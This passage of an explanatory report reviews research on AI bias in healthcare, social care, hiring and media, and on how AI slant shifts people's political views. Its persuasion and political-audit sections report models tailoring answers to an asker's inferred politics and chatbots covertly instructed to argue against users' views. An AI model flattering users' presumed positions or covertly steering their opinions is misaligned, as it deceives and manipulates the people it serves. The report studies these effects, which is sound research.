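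A 2025 experiment by Omar and colleagues covered tests and treatment as well as urgency. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's stated identity. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For LGBTQIA+ patients, recommendations for mental health assessment rose about six- to sevenfold. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as having a high income.

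In some of these comparisons, it is unclear which group is worse off. An extra scan may find a tumour. An unnecessary invasive procedure carries risks, and a psychiatric referral may delay treatment for a physical illness. The patterns also vary by model. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, Qwen suggested that women needed less pain medication. Kearney and colleagues found that, for the same symptoms, both models they tested were less likely to tell older users to see a doctor but more likely to tell most non-White groups to do so.

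The 2026 audit that found no significant effect of names on hiring also found none on triage. It tested newer models, and a name is a weaker cue than an explicit label such as "homeless", so this result and the findings of bias from explicit labels can both be right.

### What governments use and what they check

In England, social workers mostly use these tools to transcribe conversations and draft paperwork. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that found 85 local authorities were using AI transcription in social care. CARE adds that some official records have contained false warnings of suicidal thoughts. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that the Institute interviewed 39 social workers from 17 councils. Many welcomed the time saved, but the Institute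 called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch".

Councils' published results mostly concern efficiency. In Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool*, practitioners report saving about 11 hours a week, and 95% of staff in the pilot wanted to keep the tool. On 20 November 2026, the government published non-binding national guidance on AI in social care. The announcement, the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), reports that a pilot in Swindon cut administrative time by 63%, but gives no figure for whether the tool served different groups equally well. The time savings are a benefit, especially if staff spend the hours with clients, but they don't show that the tools are fair.

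The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), which decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults in the UK, already uses AI to summarise each referral submitted online. Its decisions can end a career. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) examines the official record of the new tool. About 16 caseworkers handle roughly 1,200 cases a month, or three or four per person each working day. They still make every decision and must check the source documents. The DBS tested the tool on invented data, 15 redacted training cases and about 140 real ones, but Illingworth found no published accuracy figure.

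The DBS tool cites a source for each point in its summary, and automated checks look for claims that the retrieved passages do not support. Illingworth objects that a summary could miss an entire page and still pass. Rickman's results give reason to worry about this, since Gemma's summaries of women were mostly true but incomplete. The official record does list over-reliance on the summaries as a risk. Its remedies are training, compulsory reading of the sources, management oversight and quality checks.

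The City of Amsterdam has gone further and published bias scores for the models it might use. Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026), in *From Values to Benchmarks*, tested more than 30 models in Dutch. Two of the scores, for age and disability, come from questions that tempt a model to rely on a stereotype. The other two, for gender and country of origin, come from simulated hiring decisions and measure the largest difference in selection rates between groups. Lower is better in every column except quality of information, which this selection leaves out:

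| Model | Age | Disability | Gender | Origin | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 | $0.15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.07 | $0.43 |
| GPT-5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.09 | $0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | $1.55 |

Across all the models, bias had no clear relationship with cost, so a city cannot count on a more expensive model being less biased. But the bias scores do not cover the tasks Amsterdam's staff most want help with: summarising documents and simplifying official language. The city tested the quality of the models' summaries and, separately, the bias in their hiring decisions. It did not check whether a summary changes with the gender or origin of the person described. Rickman has published code for that kind of test.

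The city's expert advisers and its staff also had different priorities. Six of the seven advisers who answered a questionnaire gave inclusion the highest rating, while the 429 users of the city's internal chatbot who replied to a similar survey cared far more about quality and factual accuracy. User demand alone is therefore unlikely to lead to a fairness check.

### One provider, and a duty to explain

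Someone who needs home care can usually apply to only one council and cannot switch to one with a better model, whereas a job applicant rejected by one employer can apply to another. Private firms lose customers when their service is bad enough, which gives them some reason to fix it, but a council that underestimates people's needs may spend less.

Public bodies are also supposed to give reasons. When the DBS is considering barring someone, it sends them a letter with the information it is relying on and gives them eight weeks to respond. This is a good safeguard against a false allegation in a summary, but it doesn't protect a child at risk if an omission leads a caseworker to close a referral too early, because no letter goes out. Giving reasons can also fail in care decisions. A manager may honestly tell Mrs Smith that she gets two hours a week because she is "independent", but she can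 challenge that explanation only if she knows what the original notes said and that a model left some of it out.

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights warned in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people are often unaware of AI systems that affect them, and that gaps in regulation will leave some without redress. It considers the risks especially acute for groups that are already marginalised. People who seek care or benefits may also be ill, short of money or unsure of the official language, which makes it harder to appeal. The committee criticised developers' freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Liability may then pass to individual staff, since social workers could face professional or legal consequences for errors in AI-written notes, according to Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action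 over AI inaccuracies*.

Checking summaries against the notes takes up time that the tools are meant to save. In November 2026, Eichler reported in *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* that an AI tool could help replace more than 20 jobs that the county council was cutting. If a council uses all the time saved to cut jobs, its remaining staff will have little time to check the summaries for omissions. Giving clients both the summary and the original notes before a decision would let some of them catch omissions, though those too ill to read the notes would need someone to check for them.

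## Media: how skewed portrayals and slanted text affect beliefs

A biased care summary causes harm through a manager's decision, whereas the harm from an illustration or a political article depends largely on how it affects the people who see it. Measuring that effect requires experiments that show people different content and then compare what they believe or do, because counting the men in a set of pictures only shows how skewed the set is.

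### Pictures and descriptions of groups

Some recent image models exaggerate real imbalances. GPT Image 2, for example, overstated the share of men in the lecture illustrations that Entezami and colleagues generated. A skew in age is harder to notice. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. Women appeared younger than men on all five platforms, although the US census shows no systematic age difference between men and women at work. The gap tended to be wider for well-paid and high-status occupations, but the correlations were weak, at around 0.1.

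In June 2024 they also had GPT-4o mini, a small model that newer ones have since replaced, write 34,560 CVs for named applicants. The women in these CVs were on average 1.6 years younger than men in the same occupation and had 0.9 years less experience. When the model scored the CVs, older men got the highest scores, but young women outscored young men.

To test the effect on beliefs, Guilbeault and colleagues ran an experiment with 459 Americans. One group searched Google Images for various occupations, uploaded a picture for each and estimated the average age of people in that occupation. A control group searched for things like apples and guitars before making the same estimates. The first group's estimates were 1.75 years lower than the control group's when the uploaded picture showed a woman and 0.64 years higher when it showed a man.

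Participants chose the pictures themselves, so someone who already imagined a young woman in the job may have picked a picture to match. People in the control group, who saw no pictures of workers, already guessed an age 2.15 years lower for occupations they thought of as female. The pictures widened that gap by another 0.84 years, a modest effect measured straight after exposure. The experiment used search results and did not test generated pictures, though there is little reason to expect a generated picture of the same woman to have a different effect.

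Written descriptions can make people's judgements more or less stereotyped. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, participants chose character traits for men and women, first alone and then with short descriptions by GPT-3.5. Descriptions that fitted gender stereotypes made the choices more stereotyped, and descriptions that challenged them had the opposite effect. The effects were very large, but participants had the model's help while choosing, so they may have followed its advice without changing their beliefs.

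### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Text can also be slanted towards a viewpoint. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known early experiment, in which 1,506 people were asked to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant, built on the now obsolete GPT-3, that suggested text for one side. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that these participants were twice as likely as people without help to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. Their answers in a survey afterwards also moved towards its side.

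*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a larger follow-up study that Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others published in March 2026. In the first of its two experiments, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, and GPT-3.5 offered some of them phrases of about 24 words in favour of it. Opinions in that group ended up nearly half a point closer, on a five-point scale, to the position the suggestions favoured. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of the group who never accepted a suggestion. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect, so the information alone does not explain the result.

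The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote, with suggestions from GPT-4, about the death penalty, felons' voting rights, fracking or genetically modified organisms. Opinions shifted again. Most participants denied that the assistant had influenced them, and about three-quarters called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Neither experiment measured whether the new opinions lasted.

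*Reactive Writers (2026)* offers a plausible explanation, though its evidence is not strictly causal. A suggestion catches writers' attention as they decide what to say next, and they then adapt it to their own tone and experience. By the end, the argument may feel like their own.

Assistants that aren't told to take sides also change how opinions come across. In a study by Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political issues, then edited versions by Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o until these reflected their views. They changed only 23% of the AI drafts. Other people, who didn't know AI was involved, rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales than the writers' own.

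Readers also thought the AI-assisted writers were better educated, richer and more likely to be native English speakers. This resembles erasure because it gives everyone the voice of a dominant group, but most writers preferred the AI version. In a later test with 7,996 readers, AI text moved opinions 1.4 points further than human text. Röttger and colleagues cite research that found AI-written text in major outlets' news articles and in speeches to national legislatures, so this confident style already reaches the public.

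### Talking with a partisan chatbot

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 American Democrats and Republicans talk with GPT-3.5. The participants did not know that the model had instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, they played a mayor dividing money between four services, showed the model their plan and then revised it. Conversations averaged only five exchanges.

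Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. All versions used much the same persuasive techniques but stressed different considerations, such as security or equality. The study measured only immediate effects.

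*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions (2026)* reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most, so opinion surveys are a poor guide to what people will do.

Whether a warning helps seems to depend on the setting. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The participants then talked with GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.5, which argued for a political position. Without the warning, opinions moved by about 8.4 points out of 100. The warning roughly halved the change and did not significantly lower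 general trust in AI.

Warnings failed in the autocomplete experiment, whether they came before or after writing. Röttger and colleagues likewise found that disclaimers about distortion did not lead writers to edit more. People can discount an opponent's arguments in a debate with a chatbot, but it is probably harder to discount a sentence that has become part of their own essay. This explanation is a guess, because the experiments also differed in their topics, models and wording.

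Warning people about a chatbot's bias can also make them less likely to accept its accurate corrections. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities (2026)*, telling people that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it 28% less effective at correcting their mistaken beliefs.

### Measuring political slant

The researchers in most of these experiments chose which side the model took. How far ordinary models lean is a separate matter, and there are several ways to measure it:

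- Questionnaires: researchers give the model a political test and score its answers. *Large Means Left (2025)* used a German voting-advice tool and found that larger models leaned further left, by an amount that varied with the language.
- Vocabulary: *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse (2026)* scores text from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by looking for words and phrases typical of each side's speeches in Congress.
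- Graded answers: in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training (2026)*, another model places each answer on a scale between a left-wing and a right-wing reference answer. It also scores helpfulness, so that a model cannot pass by avoiding the question.
- Comparison with voters: researchers ask the model questions from an opinion survey and calculate whether its answers are closer to those of Democrats or Republicans.

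For the comparison with voters, the usual measure is the normalised Wasserstein distance. If a question has K answers in order, and F(k) is the share of responses that fall in the first k of them, then:

distance = [ |F_model(1) − F_group(1)| + … + |F_model(K−1) − F_group(K−1)| ] / (K − 1)

Suppose a model answers "agree", "unsure" and "disagree" 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, while Democrats split 60%, 20% and 20%, and Republicans 20%, 20% and 60%. The model's distance from Democrats is (0.10 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.10, and its distance from Republicans is (0.50 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.50, so it is closer to Democrats. This distance measures how much the model's answers resemble each party's, which doesn't show whether the model is fair. If the evidence on a question favours one party's answer, an accurate model will be closer to that party.

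Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, applied this measure and two questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All six leaned left on all three tests. The researchers then repeated 500 survey questions on which the parties differ most, adding a few words about who was asking:

| Who is asking | Questions on which the model is closer to Democrats |
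|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

When the asker claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI, the models answered much as they did when no asker was described. When asked on a sample of questions which answer the unidentified asker wanted to hear, they picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that a standard test partly measures how models adapt to a presumed left-leaning academic. That is a reasonable reading, but the added sentence was "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and a model could take it as a request to answer like a conservative Republican, so some of the swing may be role-play.

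These results help explain why a developer's test and a user's impression can disagree even when both people are honest. A test with fixed, anonymous questions measures the model's default positions, whereas users reveal their politics as they talk. *Framing the Narrative (2026)* found that the positions of ten models shifted with the user's terminology, the assumptions in a question and the user's stated ideology. The test's reference answers also matter, because a user who thinks the midpoint between them is in the wrong place will see bias in an answer that the test scores as balanced.

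Users are not reliable judges of bias either. In the study by Fisher and colleagues, only 54% of those who talked to a partisan model noticed its bias, and their views shifted about as much as those of people who didn't notice. The study's neutral model declined to take a position on 76% of the questions in a political test, yet it moved both Democrats and Republicans towards the liberal side on topics such as building more multifamily housing. A model can therefore look neutral when asked for its opinions and still influence people through the information it selects, although in this case the information may simply have been persuasive.

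Evidence from 2026 suggests that models' answers lean left of the American centre by default but shift considerably when the models have information about who is asking. Newer models have since replaced the six that Törnberg and Schimmel tested, so the default may have changed.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Most experiments pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot, which few people do otherwise. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) therefore built their own chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

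Eight weeks of the hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued its case openly moved another group's opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues estimate that if the scheme had been on a ballot, the hidden campaign would have changed the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference. The chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of users never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation topics to create openings. But even among users who did encounter it, opinions moved by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. A passing mention is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

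The campaign also led users to rate the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and made them less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

A chatbot might have larger effects than this experiment found. The instruction was deliberately restrained, covered one issue and did not involve retraining the model. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive content. However, Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, and they expect even smaller effects on more divisive issues.

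### Small effects and a billion users

The main objection to worrying about slanted AI is that media effects are usually small and fade. The result from everyday use is about as small as the effect of a campaign advertisement on how voters see a candidate. Larger effects also shrink with time. Velez and colleagues followed up a side experiment in which people discussed social media with a chatbot that favoured it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI (2025)* and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, contacted people again after openly persuasive conversations about British politics:

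| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the first effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | 3 weeks | 60% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 5–10 months | 14% |

These figures come from different topics and groups of people, so they do not form a single curve. In the longest follow-up, the effect of a single conversation (median length 14 minutes) fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, but it was still detectable months later.

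Even small effects can matter when a billion people use the same few systems. Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". Long exposure to a slanted source can also have larger effects than a single message. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the arrival of Fox News in 1996 persuaded 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Epistemic Risks* that persuasion, reliance on AI for thinking, and feedback loops between people and models reinforce one another.

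The reply is right about close elections, but a small effect adds up across a billion users only if most of them encounter the slant and it pushes them in the same direction. Velez and colleagues quote Anthropic figures showing that elections and voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, though politics and social issues, broadly defined, made up nearly 6%. A model that adapts to its users would also push the left further left and the right further right. The two sides might then drift apart while average opinion barely moved, and an experiment that reports only an average shift in one direction would miss this.

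So far, there is also little evidence that small effects add up. In the weekly surveys by Velez and colleagues, the effect of the hidden campaign did not grow over time. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for persuasion had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. Still, even these users averaged fewer than two such conversations in eight weeks, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who discuss politics with a chatbot every day.

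A longer trial could help show which position is right. Researchers would randomly assign people to existing models with different default slants for a year or more, measure their views on many issues and their actual political behaviour, and keep measuring after they stopped using the model. If the sceptics are right, the effect should level off early and disappear once people stop. If the effect instead grows with use, persists after people stop and shifts most users in the same direction, the argument from scale is much stronger.

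Such a trial would have to be large. A trial can reliably detect an effect only if the effect is at least about 2.8 times its standard error. The field experiment had a standard error of 0.018 with 2,566 people at the final survey. Detecting an effect of 0.01 would require a standard error about five times smaller. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, that would take about 25 times as many people, or about 64,000. A trial of portrayals could be simpler. Researchers could randomly give some school classes career materials whose pictures match the workforce and others the pictures a model produces by default, then ask the pupils months later who does these jobs and which ones they would consider.

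## How a bias spreads: deferring reviewers, shared models and feedback loops

A biased shortlist does limited damage if the recruiter overrules it, if other employers use different tools, and if the next model is trained on better decisions. Without these protections, one model's bias can spread across a whole labour market. Most research on this concerns hiring, though much of the reasoning also applies to care assessments and university admissions.

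### Reviewers who follow the recommendation

Employers usually rely on human review to catch a biased recommendation. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. They tested whether 528 reviewers in the United States would resist a biased assistant across 16 occupations. Half of the occupations were well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half were low paid, such as housekeeper.

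Participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were men with similar qualifications, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unsuitable, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant picked that candidate. Every remaining set of three therefore favoured either the White candidates or the others, by two to one.

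Participants did the first round alone and the next three with a simulated assistant, which was neutral in one round, moderately biased in another and severely biased in a third. The severely biased assistant recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For moderate bias, the researchers copied the rates at which three older models had preferred White candidates in a similar task, or reversed them. The participants' figures below are estimates from a statistical model of 1,526 rounds:

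| Assistant | Well-paid jobs: assistant favoured White candidates | Well-paid jobs: participants did | Low-paid jobs: assistant favoured White candidates | Low-paid jobs: participants did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
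| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

People who chose alone or with a neutral assistant showed no significant racial preference. When the assistant was moderately biased, people's choices were about as skewed as its recommendations. They departed noticeably from its recommendations only when the bias was severe, and even then their choices matched them 85% to 91% of the time. The evidence is weaker for moderate bias, because three of the eight comparisons with no advice or neutral advice were not statistically significant.

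Having a low opinion of the assistant did little to protect people from its bias. People who rated its advice as poor were still 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates for well-paid jobs when it was severely biased against those candidates. Among people who called the advice unimportant, severe bias shifted choices by only 4 points when it matched familiar stereotypes, but by 49 points when it ran against them. Reviewers may be better at spotting a prejudice they already know about. That would be a problem with recent models, several of which slightly favour Black or female applicants.

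Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take an implicit association test before screening candidates. In this test, people sort faces or names, along with words such as "capable", as fast as they can. Taking it first shifted choices away from stereotypes by about 13 points, for example towards Black candidates for well-paid jobs. This is only weak evidence that the test works as a remedy, because no individual comparison was statistically significant. The shift is also averaged over all rounds, including those without biased advice, so it does not show that the test made participants rely less on the assistant.

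### How far the result carries over

The experiment probably overstates how often a professional would follow a biased tool. The four main candidates were nearly tied, so participants could follow the assistant's advice without choosing a noticeably weaker candidate. A recruiter choosing between a strong applicant and a weak one has more reason to disagree. Participants came from an online panel and would never have to work with the person they picked. But those with hiring experience showed no detectable difference in behavior, and real recruiters are also short of time.

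The simulation matters less, since participants saw ticks and crosses that a real model could have produced. But the moderate bias came from models that strongly preferred White names, while recent chatbots show much smaller gaps. The experiment measures how people respond to a bias of that size and provides little evidence of how biased current tools are.

Experts with a good record may defer far less. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked at 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. Adjusted for movement towards the true outcome, the crowd's forecasts moved only about 2% of the way towards the predictions of three language models. This shift was indistinguishable from zero, though the sample was too small to rule out a shift of 7%. The models were much less accurate than the crowd, so forecasters had good reason to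 ignore them.

People who chose alone were even-handed, so one possible remedy is for reviewers to record their own choice before they see the model's. Wilson and colleagues did not test this, and it would use up much of the time the tool saves. An employer could instead do it for a random sample of applications and check whether reviewers change their choices after seeing the recommendation.

### Ten employers and one model

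Suppose a qualified applicant applies to ten employers, and each one's screening tool has a 0.3 chance of wrongly rejecting her. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is:

0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000059, or about 6 in a million

If all ten employers use one deterministic model and give it the same information, they all make the same decision, so the chance that an applicant is wrongly rejected by all ten is 0.3. Out of a million such applicants, 300,000 would get no interview, compared with about 6 if the employers' errors were independent. Applicants receive an average of three wrongful rejections in both cases, but sharing a model concentrates the rejections on the same people. An audit of any single employer would miss this because its error rate is still 30%.

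Even partly overlapping errors can make it much more likely that every tool rejects the same applicant. Suppose the ten tools are different, but all of them mark down the same half of the applicants for something such as a career break. Each tool rejects those applicants with probability 0.5 and the rest with probability 0.1. The average rejection rate is still 0.3, but the chance that all ten tools reject an applicant rises to about 490 in a million, some 80 times the figure for independent errors.

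Human review could undo much of this. If a reviewer at each employer independently overturned one in ten of the shared model's wrongful rejections, the chance of ten rejections would fall from 30% to 0.3 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 10%. If they overturned one in five, it would fall to 3%. A weak reviewer helps this much because the applicant needs only one employer to catch the mistake. But this works only if reviewers look at rejected applications, and at many employers that screen thousands of people, they never do.

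### When a more accurate algorithm lowers the quality of hiring

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that a shared algorithm can also harm the employers who use it. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can either have its own staff rank the candidates or buy a vendor's ranking, which is the same for both firms. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

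If both firms buy the ranking, the second firm to hire gets that ranking's second choice, so a single mistake can mislead both. If they rank separately, the second firm brings a fresh judgement. The proof relies on two conditions. Let π and σ be independent rankings of equal accuracy, with π₁ and π₂ the values of the first and second candidates in π. The first condition is:

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

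One condition is that when the two rankings disagree about who is best, each one's first choice is still worth more on average than its second. The other is that the second firm does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under these conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the staff and that both firms would rationally adopt, although both would be better off if neither did.

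An invented example shows how this works. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. When staff rank them, each pair in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely, so the best candidate comes first 57% of the time. The algorithm is slightly better: each wrongly ordered pair multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.46, and the best candidate comes first 60% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire is then:

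| | Rival uses its staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its staff | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Whatever the rival does, a firm gains by switching to the algorithm. Once both have switched, each gets 6.18 instead of 6.21.

That loss is only about half of one per cent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a hiring market of this general kind and concludes that overall welfare does not seem to be at grave risk. The stronger objection to shared models is therefore that they may shut particular people out.

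Even then, a shared ranking is less harsh than a shared pass mark. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a candidate rejected by one firm may still be hired by another, because each firm chooses from whichever candidates remain. If ten firms with one vacancy each share a ranking, the person in fourth place gets the fourth job. The calculation with ten employers assumed a pass mark, which is closer to how large companies screen applicants before interviews.

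### Different models, similar mistakes

Buying from different suppliers helps only if their models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies built them.

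*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (late 2026) reports similar evidence. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) puts a number on how little variety there is. If n estimates have errors with an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth this many independent estimates:

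n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When small models estimated rough quantities, the correlation between them (ρ) was 0.591. Thirty estimates from different models therefore carried about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others, so changing supplier would not have made the estimates much more independent.

Unlike these tests, hiring mostly lacks correct answers, so Kim and colleagues also had 20 models, now old, rate real résumés for real jobs. They then simulated markets in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If all firms use one model, 75% of applicants get no interview. When 20 firms each picked a model at random, around 20% got none, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms decided independently. Using a variety of models therefore removes most of the exclusion but leaves far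 more than independent decisions would. Some of the applicants who got no interviews were unsuitable, and the measure does not separate them out.

Shared models also had some advantages for applicants. When each firm could hire only one person, those who found jobs liked them better, because the favoured applicants had more offers to choose from. Applying widely also mattered less. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model. This helps people who have little time to apply, though not those the model rates poorly.

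### Agreement on merit and agreement on age

Whether exclusion is unfair depends on what the models agree about. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open models choose between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations, varying the race, gender and age of one candidate. They counted that candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models preferred the rival more than half the time. If each model's preference were a coin toss, this would happen to about 1% of candidates. It happened to 5.6% before the models' post-training and 17.3% afterwards.

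Most of the increase seems to come from better judgement. Post-trained models gave more weight to whether a candidate's skills, degree and past jobs fitted the vacancy, and any reviewer should favour candidates who fit better. But post-training also lowered the callback rate of older applicants by 3.6 percentage points on average, and the rate fell in eight of the ten models. Candidates aged 45 to 58 faced systemic exclusion 20.1% of the time, compared with 14.5% for those aged 22 to 35.

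Only the graduation year revealed a candidate's age, so the older version listed no more experience than the younger one. This may explain part of the gap, because a short work history looks worse at 55 than at 25. The models were also much smaller than the leading ones. Still, an older applicant who faces this bias at one employer would probably face it at the next, even if the employers used different models.

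### Four million real applications

The best evidence about real applicants comes from non-generative software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the applicants had played online games made by the vendor pymetrics, whose models compared their play with that of the employer's current staff. The researchers found only 42 models that served more than one employer, but applicants' game results carried over to later applications for up to 330 days.

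The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If decisions were independent, about 3% of people with four applications should have been rejected from all four, by a rough calculation, but 10% were. Bommasani and colleagues report that 4% of those with ten applications were rejected from all ten, also more than chance predicts. However, only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so that 4% is about 20 people.

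They also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, and every applicant passed at least 52. However, applicants would have to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed Kline, Rose and Walters's 2022 experiment with invented applicants and found that companies' rejections were close to independent. The comparison probably makes the vendor look worse than it should. The invented applicants were designed to be about equally good, so there were no weak candidates for every company to turn down. The pymetrics data include no measure of quality, and some people may have failed everywhere because they suited none of the jobs.

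### When people and models learn from each other

A bias can grow as well as spread if people's decisions are used to train the next model. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that models tend to exaggerate the biases in their training data, that users adopt the exaggerated biases, and that the results are then used to train the next model. Its claim that many biases increase with each generation does not fit the hiring audits, where later models did not show GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for White names.

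Experiments support part of this loop. According to *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), Glickman and Sharot (2025) found that interaction with AI can amplify small initial biases in perceptual, emotional and social judgements. This goes further than deference, because a reviewer who only defers to a tool might still judge fairly without it.

A simple calculation shows when such a loop grows and when it dies out. Let b be the bias in the current round of decisions, in percentage points, and b₀ the bias of people who judge independently. Let w be the weight of the model's output in the next round, and a the factor by which the model exaggerates what it learned. Then:

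next b = (1 − w) × b₀ + w × a × b

If w × a is below 1, the bias settles at (1 − w) × b₀ / (1 − w × a). Suppose independent judgement has a bias of 2 points and the model amplifies bias by half, so a is 1.5. The bias then settles at 3 points if the weight on the model is 0.4, and at 8 points if the weight is 0.6. With a weight of 0.7, w × a exceeds 1 and the bias keeps growing until something else stops it. The bias falls to zero only if independent judgement is unbiased and w × a is below 1. With a weight of 0.4, an inherited bias would then shrink by 40% each round.

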